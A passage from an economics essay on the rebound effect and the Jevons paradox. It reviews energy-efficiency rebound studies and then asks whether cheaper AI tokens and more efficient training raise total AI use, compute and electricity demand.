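3. Each unit of heat or motion now needs 1 percent less energy, so energy per unit of output changes by about σ − 1 percent.
4. The economy also becomes slightly more productive, and the extra output needs energy too.

If σ is 1, energy per unit of output doesn't change, so total energy use rises with output. Suppose energy accounts for 5 percent of costs, and capital and labour are fixed. A 10 percent efficiency gain then raises both output and energy use by about 0.5 percent, whereas an engineer would have expected energy use to fall by 9 percent. If σ is 0, firms use inputs in fixed proportions and rebound almost disappears.

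Saunders wrote that the analysis fell well short of proving the postulate but made it much harder to dismiss, since the necessary conditions might hold in the United States. He added that using capital and labour more efficiently can also raise energy use.

The result depends on strong assumptions, including that the efficiency gain costs nothing and that firms can swap energy for other inputs fairly easily. *The Energy Rebound Battle*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the outcome as depending entirely on how easily firms can make that swap. Gillingham and colleagues object that with only one good in the model, consumers treat energy-intensive goods as perfect substitutes for everything else, so the possibility of backfire is built in. Modellers can get almost any answer depending on the production function they choose.

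They expect energy and other inputs to be complements rather than substitutes, and cite a simulation by other economists that set σ at 0.8. But in the simplified reasoning above, a σ of 0.8 gives a rebound of about 80 percent before any growth in output, which is substantial but short of backfire.

### Driving and household energy

Greening, Greene and Difiglio (2000), in *Energy efficiency and consumption*, surveyed earlier measurements and described rebound as partly offsetting the energy savings. They also warned that researchers define rebound differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

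Most studies of direct rebound never observe an efficiency gain. They observe a change in the price of fuel or electricity and assume that people react in the same way to a cheaper mile whatever made it cheaper. Gillingham and colleagues selected recent estimates with the most careful designs, mainly studies that followed the same places or households over time or used experiments. These are some of them, with elasticities as positive numbers:

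| Place and period | Service or fuel | Price elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2003–2004 | Household electricity | 0.10 |
| California, 1999–2007 | Household electricity | 0.09 |
| Connecticut, 2011 | Household electricity | 0.12 |
| Canada, 1990–2004 | Driving | 0.08 |
| California, 2001–2009 | Driving, new vehicles | 0.23 |
| Germany, 1997–2009 | Driving | 0.46 |
| United States, 1975–1980 | Petrol | 0.21–0.34 |
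| United States, 2001–2006 | Petrol | 0.03–0.08 |

Estimates of direct rebound from these and similar studies range from 5 to 40 percent, and most are between 5 and 25 percent. Estimates from poorer countries fall in a similar range, though they rest on worse data. The selected estimates all cover the short or medium run, and the long-run response is probably larger.

The best long-run evidence comes from driving. *Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel* (Small and Van Dender, 2007) uses data from US states between 1966 and 2001. Its model treats fuel efficiency as something drivers partly choose, since people who expect to drive a lot have a reason to buy efficient cars. Comparing drivers of efficient and inefficient cars would therefore mislead. The model also accounts for how strict fuel-economy standards were.

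Small and Van Dender estimated a rebound of 4.5 percent in the short run and 22.2 percent in the long run at average conditions over the period. Under the conditions of 1997–2001, the figures were 2.2 and 10.7 percent, and with fuel prices 58 percent higher they would have been 3.1 and 15.3 percent. (The 4.5 percent is the average for the whole period, although Gillingham and colleagues list it as an estimate for 1997–2001.) Rebound fell mainly because incomes rose. Higher incomes probably reduce rebound partly because a richer driver's time is worth more, so fuel is a smaller share of a trip's total cost, including the driver's time, which lowers s in the rebound formula.

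Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Rebound 2007* uses US national data from 1966 to 2007. It found that Americans drove less when petrol prices rose, but it found no direct effect of fuel efficiency on driving. If people watch petrol prices more closely than their miles per gallon, price elasticities overstate rebound. Other researchers have found that drivers respond to efficiency as strongly as to price, or more strongly, so the question remains open.

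Field studies of appliances avoid that problem by observing what people do when they get more efficient machines. In one experiment, the economist Lucas Davis followed households that received efficient washing machines and estimated an elasticity of just 0.06. The new machines were also larger and gentler on clothes, and households did the extra washing in fuller loads.

A much larger study, *Cash for Coolers* (Davis, Fuchs and Gertler, 2014), had less encouraging results. It used the electricity bills of Mexico's residential customers to evaluate a government programme that helped 1.9 million households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient models between 2009 and 2012. Replacing a refrigerator cut a household's electricity use by 8 percent, about a quarter of the saving that planners had forecast, while replacing an air conditioner increased it. An earlier draft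 estimated a decrease of 11 kilowatt-hours a month for refrigerators and an increase of 6 for air conditioners.

Refrigerators run all day whatever they cost to run, so some of the 75 percent shortfall in their savings may come from larger new models or overly optimistic forecasts instead of rebound. A family in a hot climate, by contrast, can easily run a quieter or cheaper-to-run air conditioner for longer. Gillingham and colleagues add that the households received a subsidy, which left them with more money to spend. The study measures the effect of the whole programme, which is what a government needs to know, but it can't isolate the response to efficiency.

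### Two centuries of lighting

*The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) reports that the real price of artificial light in Britain fell 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, and total consumption rose 40,000-fold.

If price alone explained that growth, the average price elasticity would be about 1.3. But population and income also rose, and if those increases alone would have multiplied lighting use more than 13 times, the average price elasticity was below 1. The two totals cannot show whether it was above or below 1, although people often cite them as if they could.

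Fouquet and Pearson estimated the effects of price and income on the use of light separately for different periods. They found that the price elasticity rose to 1.7 and the income elasticity to 3.5 between the 1840s and the 1890s. At those levels, a 1 percent fall in the price of light raised its use by 1.7 percent, and a 1 percent rise in income raised it by 3.5 percent. Both elasticities fell rapidly in the twentieth century.

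An elasticity of 1.7 is high enough for backfire if energy makes up more than about 59 percent of the price of light. That share is plausible for candles and gas burners, where fuel was most of the expense. But lighting became cheaper through new fuels and supply networks as well as better lamps, and only the better lamps count as an efficiency gain.

### Estimates for whole economies

Part of the economy-wide effect comes from cheaper energy, as when American drivers need less oil and its world price falls. For small changes,

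share of the saving lost = demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

With a demand elasticity of 0.4 and a supply elasticity of 1, about 30 percent of the energy savings are lost. With a demand elasticity of 0.6 and a supply elasticity of 0.2, about 75 percent are lost. Gillingham and colleagues think 20 to 30 percent is likely for oil in the long run and know of no good evidence for electricity or gas. This effect alone can't cause backfire, because the loss stays below 100 percent as long as producers respond to price at all.

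Growth effects have no such limit. An efficiency gain can make energy-intensive industries more profitable, so that they expand. It can also lead to inventions elsewhere, as when carmakers adopt lighter materials developed for aircraft. The money that people no longer spend on energy can put idle workers and equipment to use. Simulation models of the British economy have produced everything from a negative rebound, in which energy use falls by more than engineers expected, to massive backfire. Gillingham and colleagues consider two rebound estimates usable for sensitivity tests, 11 percent and 21 percent, though the second rises to 41 percent when the same model runs ten years longer, to 2030.

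Bruns, Moneta and Stern, in *Estimating the economy-wide rebound effect using empirically identified structural vector autoregressions* (2021), tried to estimate rebound without building the answer into a model's assumptions. They predicted energy use and related economic series from their own and each other's past values, then separated the prediction errors into statistically independent shocks. One of these is an energy-efficiency shock, a drop in energy use that changes in output or energy prices don't explain. Using monthly and quarterly US data, they found that about 100 percent of the initial energy saving was gone after four years.

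The method lets output and prices respond to efficiency, which most earlier statistical estimates did not. Its weakness is that other shocks can be mistaken for efficiency gains. A mild winter or a temporary shift away from heavy industry would also lower energy use for a given output, and when either ended, the return to normal would look like a complete rebound.

Other reviewers also lean towards high figures without claiming certainty. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy Efficiency and Economy-wide Rebound Effects*, argue that economy-wide rebound may be larger than commonly assumed, which would help to explain why energy use and output have stayed so closely tied. In many global energy scenarios that tie loosens, and in several, energy use falls while the economy grows, which has few precedents. Stern (2020) concludes that theory puts little constraint on the size of the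 rebound. He reads the history as showing that people moved towards more energy-intensive goods and services, so better technology has not reduced energy use. He notes that some recent simulations find a rebound of around 100 percent, but he wants more research before anyone relies on them.

### Why the economy-wide effect is hard to measure

Rebound is hard to measure because growth, income and new uses all change along with efficiency. If an economy grows by 3 percent a year while its energy use per unit of output falls by 2 percent, its total energy use rises by about 1 percent a year. The size of the rebound depends on how fast the economy would have grown without the efficiency gains, which nobody can observe.

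| Growth without the efficiency gains | Growth in energy use without them | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 2.9% | 5% |
| 2.0% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 1.0% | 1.0% | 100% |

All three rows are consistent with the same statistics. Small and Van Dender could compare dozens of states with different incomes, fuel prices and car fleets, but the world economy has no counterpart. As Gillingham and colleagues put it, the ideal experiment would need two worlds, one with the efficiency gain and one without.

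A small estimate of direct rebound and a large estimate of economy-wide rebound can both be right, because they include different effects. Suppose more efficient cars are expected to save 100 barrels of oil. Drivers use 20 of those barrels by driving further, and another 10 are used to produce the goods and services they buy with the money saved. Cheaper oil leads other buyers to use 25 more. These effects add up to a rebound of 55 percent. If growth effects add 5 barrels, the total reaches 60 percent, and if they add 45, it reaches 100 percent. In either case, a survey of drivers would find only the direct rebound of 20 percent.

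The size of the rebound also depends on the time horizon. In Small and Van Dender's results, the long-run response is about five times the short-run one. Most of the household studies cover a few years, while Jevons and the lighting historians looked at decades, long enough for industries to reorganise around a cheaper service.

### The dispute over backfire

Gillingham and colleagues conclude that the literature doesn't support claims of backfire. They estimate that consumers' responses cause a total rebound of 20 to 40 percent. If pressed for an overall figure, they would not expect more than 60 percent in most cases, made up of 30 percent from consumers, 25 percent from energy prices and 5 percent from growth. A shorter article by Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2013), *The rebound effect is overplayed*, gives the same upper limit and calls the subject a distraction from energy policy.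 They also argue that rebound usually benefits people, which is a separate question from its size.

Their critics reply that researchers have measured rebound where it is easiest to measure. The Breakthrough Institute's *Why Energy Efficiency May Not Decrease Energy Consumption*, which includes an explanation by Saunders, places the largest rebounds in the production of energy, materials and consumer goods. Jenkins, Nordhaus and Shellenberger (2011), in *Energy Emergence*, add that rebound effects combine and are largest across the world economy. They think that when an efficiency improvement pays for itself, rebound could cancel much, and in some cases all, of the expected energy saving.

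Steve Sorrell takes a position between the two. He led a UK Energy Research Centre assessment that drew on more than 500 studies and included a separate report on the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate. He does not treat backfire as a general law, but considers it more likely for general-purpose technologies, especially early in their spread. These technologies have many uses across many industries, and the usual examples are steam engines and electric motors.

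Gillingham and colleagues have the better evidence, but it comes mostly from mature services. A family that already has a warm house and a car heats and drives only a little more when doing so becomes cheaper. Gillingham and colleagues concede that little is known about efficiency gains that lead to further invention, the mechanism their critics care about most. The critics' cases are more relevant to new technologies, but their evidence depends on histories and models that can't rule out other causes. On present evidence, backfire is unlikely for household appliances in rich countries but quite possible for a cheap new input to industry, though no one has shown how often it happens there.

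### Which cases AI resembles

Some uses of AI look like the mature services. A company that uses a model to sort incoming invoices won't receive more of them because tokens become cheaper. When a person chats with an assistant, their time is often worth more than the tokens, just as a driver's time can be worth more than the petrol. Improvements that save only electricity are similar, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing.

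In other ways AI is closer to steam and early lighting. Many industries can use it as an input. Better chips and software lower most of the cost of a token at once, so compute is a closer equivalent of Jevons's coal than electricity is. People would also give AI systems many more tasks if the systems were cheaper or more reliable. These tasks are like Savery's engine, since a job that is too expensive to run uses no compute. Coding may be an example, because a single task can use hundreds of times the energy of a short chat.

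When an AI model becomes both cheaper and more capable, a rise in its use cannot be attributed to price alone, as with the Mexican appliances, whose quality also changed. AI companies can also put the computing they save into training better models, the kind of induced innovation on which the energy literature is least informative.

The lighting record also suggests that elasticity may change over time. Demand for light in Britain became more elastic over about half a century, then much less elastic. An elasticity estimated from a single year of AI sales could therefore be a poor guide to the next decade.

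## How demand for AI has responded to falling prices

AI models have had published token prices for only a few years, whereas historians can follow the price of light over two centuries. Token prices are also hard to interpret, because AI has become much cheaper or much more expensive depending on which model a buyer uses. A few studies measure how use responds to price alone over days or weeks, and the most careful suggests that total use rises by a smaller percentage than the price falls. Total use has still grown enormously, partly because models have improved and there are new customers.

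### Two price curves

The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given level of performance. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated it from the cost of running benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest available prices, using price data from April 2024 to November 2025. They then excluded every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell. It fell 5- to 10-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. The result for software engineering was similar but much less certain, because it came from only 19 models.

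In an earlier study, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI tracked the price per token at a given level of performance and found that it fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues think their own estimate is lower partly because they also count the number of tokens used, and reasoning models use many more per answer.

Two other estimates use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models through a single account. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the price per token of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years, or some 30-fold a year. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimated that the quality-adjusted price fell about 70 percent a year, or only 3.3-fold. The investor and writer Paul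 Kedrosky cites a 13-fold fall over the past year in *Chart of the Day* (2026). A range of 5- to 13-fold a year is a fair summary for capable models, but the rate depends heavily on the level of performance. In the science test, Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold annual fall for the highest band of scores and a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest.

Not all of this fall in price comes from using less computing. To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues studied open-weight models, which any company can run because their developers publish the trained model. Competition should therefore keep their prices close to the cost of running them. They attribute a fall of about 1.3-fold a year to better hardware and roughly 3-fold a year to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reuses their figure for the science test, 3.22-fold, with a 90 percent interval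 from 1.54 to 6.75. Together, hardware and algorithms explain a fall of about 4-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute the rest to narrower profit margins. A price cut that comes out of a seller's margin leaves the compute per token unchanged, so any extra use it attracts adds to total compute.

The cost of using the best available model, by contrast, has risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that running frontier models on the same benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. On the science test, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per run. List prices for top models also rose in 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, double the price of its Opus 5, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz in *There's not enough AI*.

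The two curves are compatible. Suppose a task costs $1 on today's best model. At the slow end of both ranges, the same quality of work will cost 20 cents a year from now, while the new best model will cost $3 and give a better result. A company that stays at today's quality will spend 80 percent less per task, and one that always buys the best will spend three times as much.

In 2025, buyers seem to have used much of the fall in prices to move to better models. Demirer and colleagues report that the average price paid on OpenRouter barely changed that year, at about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. The median score of the models that processed those tokens rose from 0.30 to 0.44, on an index where the best model scored above 0.7.

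The way AI prices fall also makes the demand response hard to measure. Zhang and colleagues found that developers of closed models, which only the developer and its partners can sell, changed a version's posted price in just 4.8 percent of the months they observed. The quality-adjusted price falls because new versions arrive. A software developer usually gets a lower price by switching to a different model, which may also be faster or more accurate. Any increase in use may therefore not be due to price alone.

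### Growth in use

Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, a 330-fold increase. In *Jevons Paradox in AI*, Dubach (2026) compares this growth with falling prices and concludes that volume is rising roughly as fast as prices are falling, so cheaper tokens alone will not increase AI revenue.

It is tempting to calculate an elasticity by comparing Google's growth with the price fall. The answer depends almost entirely on which price series one picks:

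| Assumed fall in price per year | Fall over two years | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 11-fold | 2.4 |
| 5-fold | 25-fold | 1.8 |
| 10-fold | 100-fold | 1.3 |
| 13-fold | 169-fold | 1.1 |

None of these is a measured elasticity. The calculation attributes the whole 330-fold increase to price, although Google also added AI to more products over those two years, and people who use the free ones pay no token price. If the calculation used the cost of running frontier models instead of the fixed-capability price, the elasticity would have the wrong sign, because that cost rose while use grew.

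### Identical models at different prices

A better estimate needs prices that vary while the model stays the same, which Demirer and colleagues found among open-weight models. By December 2025, 90 companies were selling access to models on OpenRouter, and 14 open-weight models were each available from at least ten of them. Companies hosting the same trained model charge very different prices for it.

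Their data cover the daily tokens that each host sold of each open-weight model, 32,539 observations in all. They estimated how sales vary with price, allowing for the host's speed, its delay before answering and the length of text it accepts:

log(tokens) = β × log(price) + speed, delay and length terms + fixed effects

With both variables in logs, β is the price elasticity with its usual negative sign. The fixed effects remove differences between groups, such as one model being more popular than another. Demirer and colleagues ran three versions of the equation, which differ mainly in these fixed effects:

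| What the comparison removes | Estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Changes over time that affect all models | −0.55 (0.09) |
| Those changes, plus lasting differences between models | −1.08 (0.19) |
| Each model's own changes from day to day, plus lasting differences between hosts of the same model | −1.11 (0.22) |

The estimate of −0.55 understates how much use responds to price, because better models cost more and also attract more use. The estimate of −1.11 avoids this problem by using days when one host changed its price and the other hosts of the same model did not, or changed theirs by a different amount. Its standard error implies a range from about −0.7 to −1.5.

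Demirer and colleagues treat an elasticity just above 1 for individual hosts as evidence against the Jevons paradox, although it looks like weak support. When one host cuts its price, some of its new sales come from other hosts and don't add to total use. Suppose two hosts each sell 100 tokens at the same price. One cuts its price by 10 percent and its sales rise to 111, while the other's fall to 92. The first host's own elasticity is 1.1. But the average price fell by about 5 percent and total use rose by 1.5 percent, so the elasticity for the two hosts together is only 0.3. If hosts face an elasticity barely above 1, the market as a whole must face a smaller one, and total spending would fall after a price cut. The argument treats spending as a stand-in for compute, which works if the price only just covers the cost of computing.

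The estimate may overstate or understate how buyers respond to price. OpenRouter's software chooses the host for many requests, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from an algorithm rather than from buyers. Busy hosts also slow down, which makes the effect of speed harder to measure, although leaving out the performance measures hardly changes the results. But 1.11 is surprisingly low for companies selling the same model, because a small price cut should attract a great many customers if buyers are watching prices closely. Many buyers probably don't notice a price change within days, in which case the figure is a poor guide to how they would respond to a lasting price cut.

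Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may take time to decide how much to use AI, so price falls over several years could raise use substantially even if daily price changes do not. The customers they studied are also unusual. They are mostly app developers and start-ups, and programming accounts for nearly half of their recent tokens.

The estimate of 1.11 is near the top of the range that Hull and Sattath cite for cloud computing. It includes switching between hosts, so a comparable figure for all AI use is probably lower. This suggests that total compute would fall after an efficiency gain, but by much less than an engineer would expect.

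Demirer and colleagues also compared use of AI models in the 20 days before and after new launches. After Claude 3.7 Sonnet launched in February 2025, its use grew almost exactly as fast as use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, inexpensive Google model without frontier abilities, launched the same month and seemed to bring new use while taking little from other models. This pattern fits the idea that low prices expand the market, while a better model mostly replaces its predecessor. The evidence is weak because the periods compared are short and other events in those weeks could have affected use.

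In a 2026 version of the study, published in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis use only the OpenRouter data. They keep the main findings on prices and turnover but no longer mention an elasticity in the abstract.

### The GPT-5.6 discount

In July 2026 OpenAI launched three versions of its GPT-5.6 model, named Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes what happened on its marketplace when Terra and Luna were discounted. Customers paid half price for both from 27 July to 14 August. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices by 20 percent for Terra and 80 percent for Luna, which brought the total discounts to 60 percent and 90 percent for the rest of the period. Sol stayed at full price, which makes it a rough control.

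| Model | Total discount | Daily tokens, compared with before | Implied spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.9 |
| Sol | none | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | – |

The last two columns apply the full discount to the whole period, although the discount was only 50 percent for the first three days. The elasticities cover one seller's products, so they include customers who switched from other products. Terra and Luna's share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent, a gain of 7.1 points. Models from other companies lost 5.3 points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain came from rivals.

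The rivals' combined share fell during the discount, but most of them had slightly higher token use. Anthropic did not. For example, if OpenRouter's total had grown from 100 units of tokens to 110, a fall in the rivals' share from 92.9 to 87.6 percent would still have meant a rise in their use from 92.9 to 96.4 units. How much use the discount took from rivals therefore depends on how much they would have grown without it, which three weeks of data cannot establish.

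When the half-price offer ended, the price customers paid at least doubled, yet over the next six days they used 1.38 times as many Terra and Luna tokens a day as during the discount. About 32 percent of the more than 100,000 customers who had tried the models kept using them, and 18 percent used them at least as heavily as before. Since most customers left or cut back, a small number of very large ones must account for the increase. The discount may have served mainly as advertising for the new models, or those customers may have finished building products that depend on the models. Either way, the temporary price cut would have had a lasting effect that an elasticity calculated only from the discount weeks would miss.

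When Sol got its own 50 percent discount on 17 August, its use jumped at once. Developers on OpenRouter clearly respond to the price of a particular model, but discounts on a few models can only partly show whether lower prices lead them to buy more AI in total.

### Use and spending in 2026

According to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), OpenRouter's customers used 44 times as many paid tokens in the week of 16 November 2026 as in the week of 5 January. They spent 7.6 times as much, and the average price per token fell by 83 percent. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) extends the comparison to late November, when token use was 52 times its January level, spending was 8.4 times its January level, and the average price was 84 percent lower.

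OpenRouter also publishes a measure of what it calls price elasticity, which was 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to 16 November. It has been falling towards 1, the level at which a price cut leaves spending unchanged, rather than "ever closer to zero", as Kedrosky describes it. At zero, buyers would ignore price. In the latest four weeks that EconoTimes reports, token use rose by 39 percent while spending stayed flat, which means the average price per token fell by 28 percent.

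Even so, this measure is not an elasticity in the economist's sense, because it compares total growth in use with the change in price. Growth has other causes. For small changes,

measured ratio = true elasticity + (growth from other causes ÷ fall in price)

Growth from other causes includes new customers and better models. The example below keeps the true elasticity at 0.8 throughout, and still the ratio moves from 5.5 to 1.2:

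| | Earlier month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price | 2% | 10% |
| Growth caused by the lower price | 1.6% | 8% |
| Growth from other causes | 9.4% | 4% |
| Total growth in tokens | 11% | 12% |
| Measured ratio | 5.5 | 1.2 |

In this example, the ratio falls because prices began to drop faster and fewer new uses appeared, not because customers became less responsive to price. OpenRouter's series could have moved for the same reasons, and the totals can't rule that out.

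The average price also depends partly on what customers buy, and agents mostly re-read cheap text from the cache. On OpenRouter an uncached input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much. Suppose a company sends 1 million uncached tokens at 80 cents, then adds an agent that re-reads 9 million cached tokens at 10 cents per million. Its token use rises 10-fold, its bill rises from $0.80 to $1.70, and its average price falls by 79 percent. Dividing the log change in use by the log change in average price would give an elasticity of about 1.5, although no seller has changed a price.

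Agents sent 19 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 and 79 percent in November 2026. In the week of 5 January, their tokens cost $1.00 per million, against $0.82 for tokens from people typing requests. By the week of 9 November, the prices were $0.12 for agents and $0.41 for people. Customers also moved to open-weight models, which handled 31 percent of tokens at the start of December 2025 and 78 percent in late November 2026, though closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending. Some customers may switch to open-weight models because they are cheaper, but switching also lowers the average price, so cause and effect run in both directions.

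OpenRouter's figures leave out subscriptions, free models and purchases made directly from AI companies. Zhang and colleagues point out that OpenRouter's buyers are those who can switch models most easily, and probably the most sensitive to price. They also found that paid revenue on OpenRouter grew faster than the revenue of the largest AI developers, so some of its growth may have come from customers who previously bought tokens elsewhere.

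Evidence from other buyers is mixed. In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, Tunguz (2026) reports that token use rose 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold among a panel of corporate customers of Ramp, a company that manages business spending. Those increases imply that the average price per token fell 58 percent. Tunguz gives a fall of 43 percent, which probably comes from a different calculation. He compares the panel's growth with the 13.6-fold growth in sales reported in Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing. A single company can grow that fast by taking customers from its rivals, so its sales are a poor guide to the whole market.

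Rising spending is also not enough to show that lower prices increased demand. Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token has fallen by more than 90 percent since 2023 and that an index of spending on language models has doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, called this "Jevons paradox in action". But the two changes cover different periods, and better models could have doubled spending even if prices had not fallen.

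### Cheap calls and systems that make many more of them

The low short-run estimates are compatible with the Jevons argument for AI. Its supporters expect the large response to come from developers who redesign their software once model calls become cheap, which takes months or years. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the mechanism as workloads crossing a threshold at which they become worth running. Many of these workloads are agents that call a model repeatedly.

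In a customer service system, for example, a single call to a model costs 1 cent and resolves 60 percent of customers' questions, while an agent that makes 80 calls per question resolves 90 percent. Each resolved question is worth $1 to the company.

| | Cost of a call | Net value per question, one call | Net value per question, 80 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 cent | $0.59 | $0.10 |
| After a tenfold price cut | 0.1 cents | $0.60 | $0.82 |

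A company that makes one call per question before a price cut and 80 afterwards makes 80 times as many calls for the same number of questions. If compute per call also falls tenfold, total compute rises 8-fold. Making more calls per task increases token use, so the price elasticity of demand for tokens can be well above 1 even when demand for the service does not respond to price.

The agent becomes the better choice only when a call costs less than about 0.38 cents. A cut from 1 cent to 0.5 would not have changed the company's choice, and an economist studying it would have concluded that demand was completely inelastic. Once the company uses the agent, another tenfold price cut saves nearly 90 percent of the remaining compute, unless someone invents an even more demanding design that is worth its cost. Across many companies with different thresholds, these jumps would average out into a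 smoother response, and its elasticity would depend on how many uses lie just below the threshold at each price.

The growth of agents on OpenRouter fits this account. In October 2026 the average agent request carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's request, and agents averaged 112 turns per conversation, compared with 6 for people. But it is unclear how much of this growth was due to price, because agents overtook people on OpenRouter in the week of 2 February, only four weeks after the week in which their requests cost more per token than people's. OpenRouter attributes the takeoff mainly to models becoming good enough to work on their own, and later to better open-weight models.

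Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of price on tokens per request in either direction. This weakens the argument only a little, because an agent can use far more tokens by making more requests of the same length. In the customer service example, tokens per request don't change.

A proper test would follow the same applications for a year or more and record how many calls each makes per completed task. It would also need price differences unrelated to the quality of the model. A provider could give a randomly chosen group of customers a lasting discount and compare them with everyone else. Researchers could also compare companies whose contracts fix prices for a year with companies that pay the current rate. They would have to separate growth from more tasks in existing applications, more calls per task, and new applications. Only the companies that sell the models have most of these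 records, and the discount on GPT-5.6 shows that they can run something close to such an experiment.

Such a test would also have to last long enough for supply to catch up. Tunguz quotes the heads of Alphabet and Amazon saying in mid-2026 that they lacked the capacity to meet demand, so estimates from that period will probably understate how much demand responds to price.

### Tokens as a measure of compute

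Token counts don't directly measure rebound in compute or electricity, because tokens differ enormously in how much computing they need. A model can read a new prompt in a single pass but has to generate its answer one step at a time. Reading cached text skips most of the calculation. Larger models also need more computing for every token. Demirer and colleagues found that the most expensive tenth of models cost 50 to 150 times more per token than the cheapest tenth, though profit margins explain some of that gap.

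OpenRouter's average prices give a rough idea of how much the mix of tokens matters. Suppose a chat's tokens are 75 percent new input and 25 percent output, while an agent's are 90 percent cached input, 9 percent new input and 1 percent output. At OpenRouter's price ratios, a million of the chat's tokens would cost about seven times as much as a million of the agent's. As agents came to account for most of the platform's use, the average token therefore took much less compute, so compute probably rose by far less than the 44-fold rise in tokens.

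Spending is a better guide to compute use, but it understates growth if computing gets cheaper. With hardware improving 1.3-fold a year and margins unchanged, the 7.6-fold rise in spending on OpenRouter between January and mid-November would have paid for about 9.5 times as much compute. If margins narrowed, the increase in compute was larger. Software improvements don't affect this calculation because they reduce the compute used per token, not the price of chip time.

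An increase of that size in ten months would easily exceed any saving from better efficiency, at least among OpenRouter's customers. It isn't known how much of the increase they would have bought even at January's prices. The calculation could also be well off, since OpenRouter resells other companies' models and doesn't see the chips that run them. Providers could remove most of the guesswork about compute by publishing the chip-hours they use for each model next to their token counts.

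## How efficiency gains turn into larger systems and more electricity use

When a given result needs less compute, an AI lab can keep the saving or use it to train a stronger model. Since 2020 the leading labs have trained stronger models and also raised their spending. Data centres' electricity use has kept growing, even though chips and software have improved quickly.

### What a lab can do with a saving

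Suppose a training run costs $100 million. A year later, the same money buys about 1.49 times as much computing, the average yearly gain since 2023 in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Training methods also improve. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Together, the two gains cut the cost of repeating last year's result by a factor of about 4.2, to about $24 million.

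| What the lab does a year later | Spending | Effective compute | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats last year's result | $24 million | unchanged | 0.25 times |
| Spends the same amount | $100 million | 4.2 times | about the same |
| Follows the frontier trend | $350 million | 15 times | up to 3.6 times |

Effective compute is compute adjusted for better methods. The last row uses Epoch AI's growth rates for frontier language models since 2020, which are 5-fold a year for training compute and 3.5-fold for its cost. The electricity column assumes that AI hardware does 40 percent more calculation per joule each year. That column probably overstates the growth in electricity use, since Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the power required to train a frontier model has roughly doubled each year. Longer training runs would explain only part of the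 gap.

Competition discourages labs from choosing the cheapest option, repeating last year's model. If two equal labs both did so, each would save $76 million and neither would lose customers. But either could take the other's customers by spending the money on a better model, so both spend it. The large share of OpenRouter spending that goes to closed models suggests that customers pay for quality.

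A simple model shows how much of this efficiency can explain. Suppose each doubling of effective compute adds the same amount, v, to what the lab earns. Let C be the compute it buys, p the price of a unit of compute and E the efficiency of its training methods:

profit = v × log₂(E × C) − p × C

The lab should keep buying compute until one more unit costs as much as it earns, which happens at C = v ÷ (p × ln 2). This amount doesn't depend on E, so a better training method makes the model stronger but leaves the lab's compute unchanged, a rebound of 100 percent. Cheaper chips raise C in proportion, so the lab spends the same amount as before. In this model, efficiency explains why training budgets didn't fall, but not why they grew 3.5-fold a year. That growth requires v to rise, because of a larger market, stronger rivals or more hopeful investors.

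It is plausible to assume that each doubling of compute adds the same amount of capability. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while training compute has grown exponentially. But a point at the top of the index may be worth more than a point lower down. If so, better methods would also give labs a reason to buy more compute.

### Chips, training methods and longer reasoning

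According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (3.3-fold a year), while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold a year). Computing per watt therefore improved about 1.4-fold a year, but the power capacity of the largest sites still more than doubled. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, and that, with better hardware, its computing power grew roughly fourfold each year.

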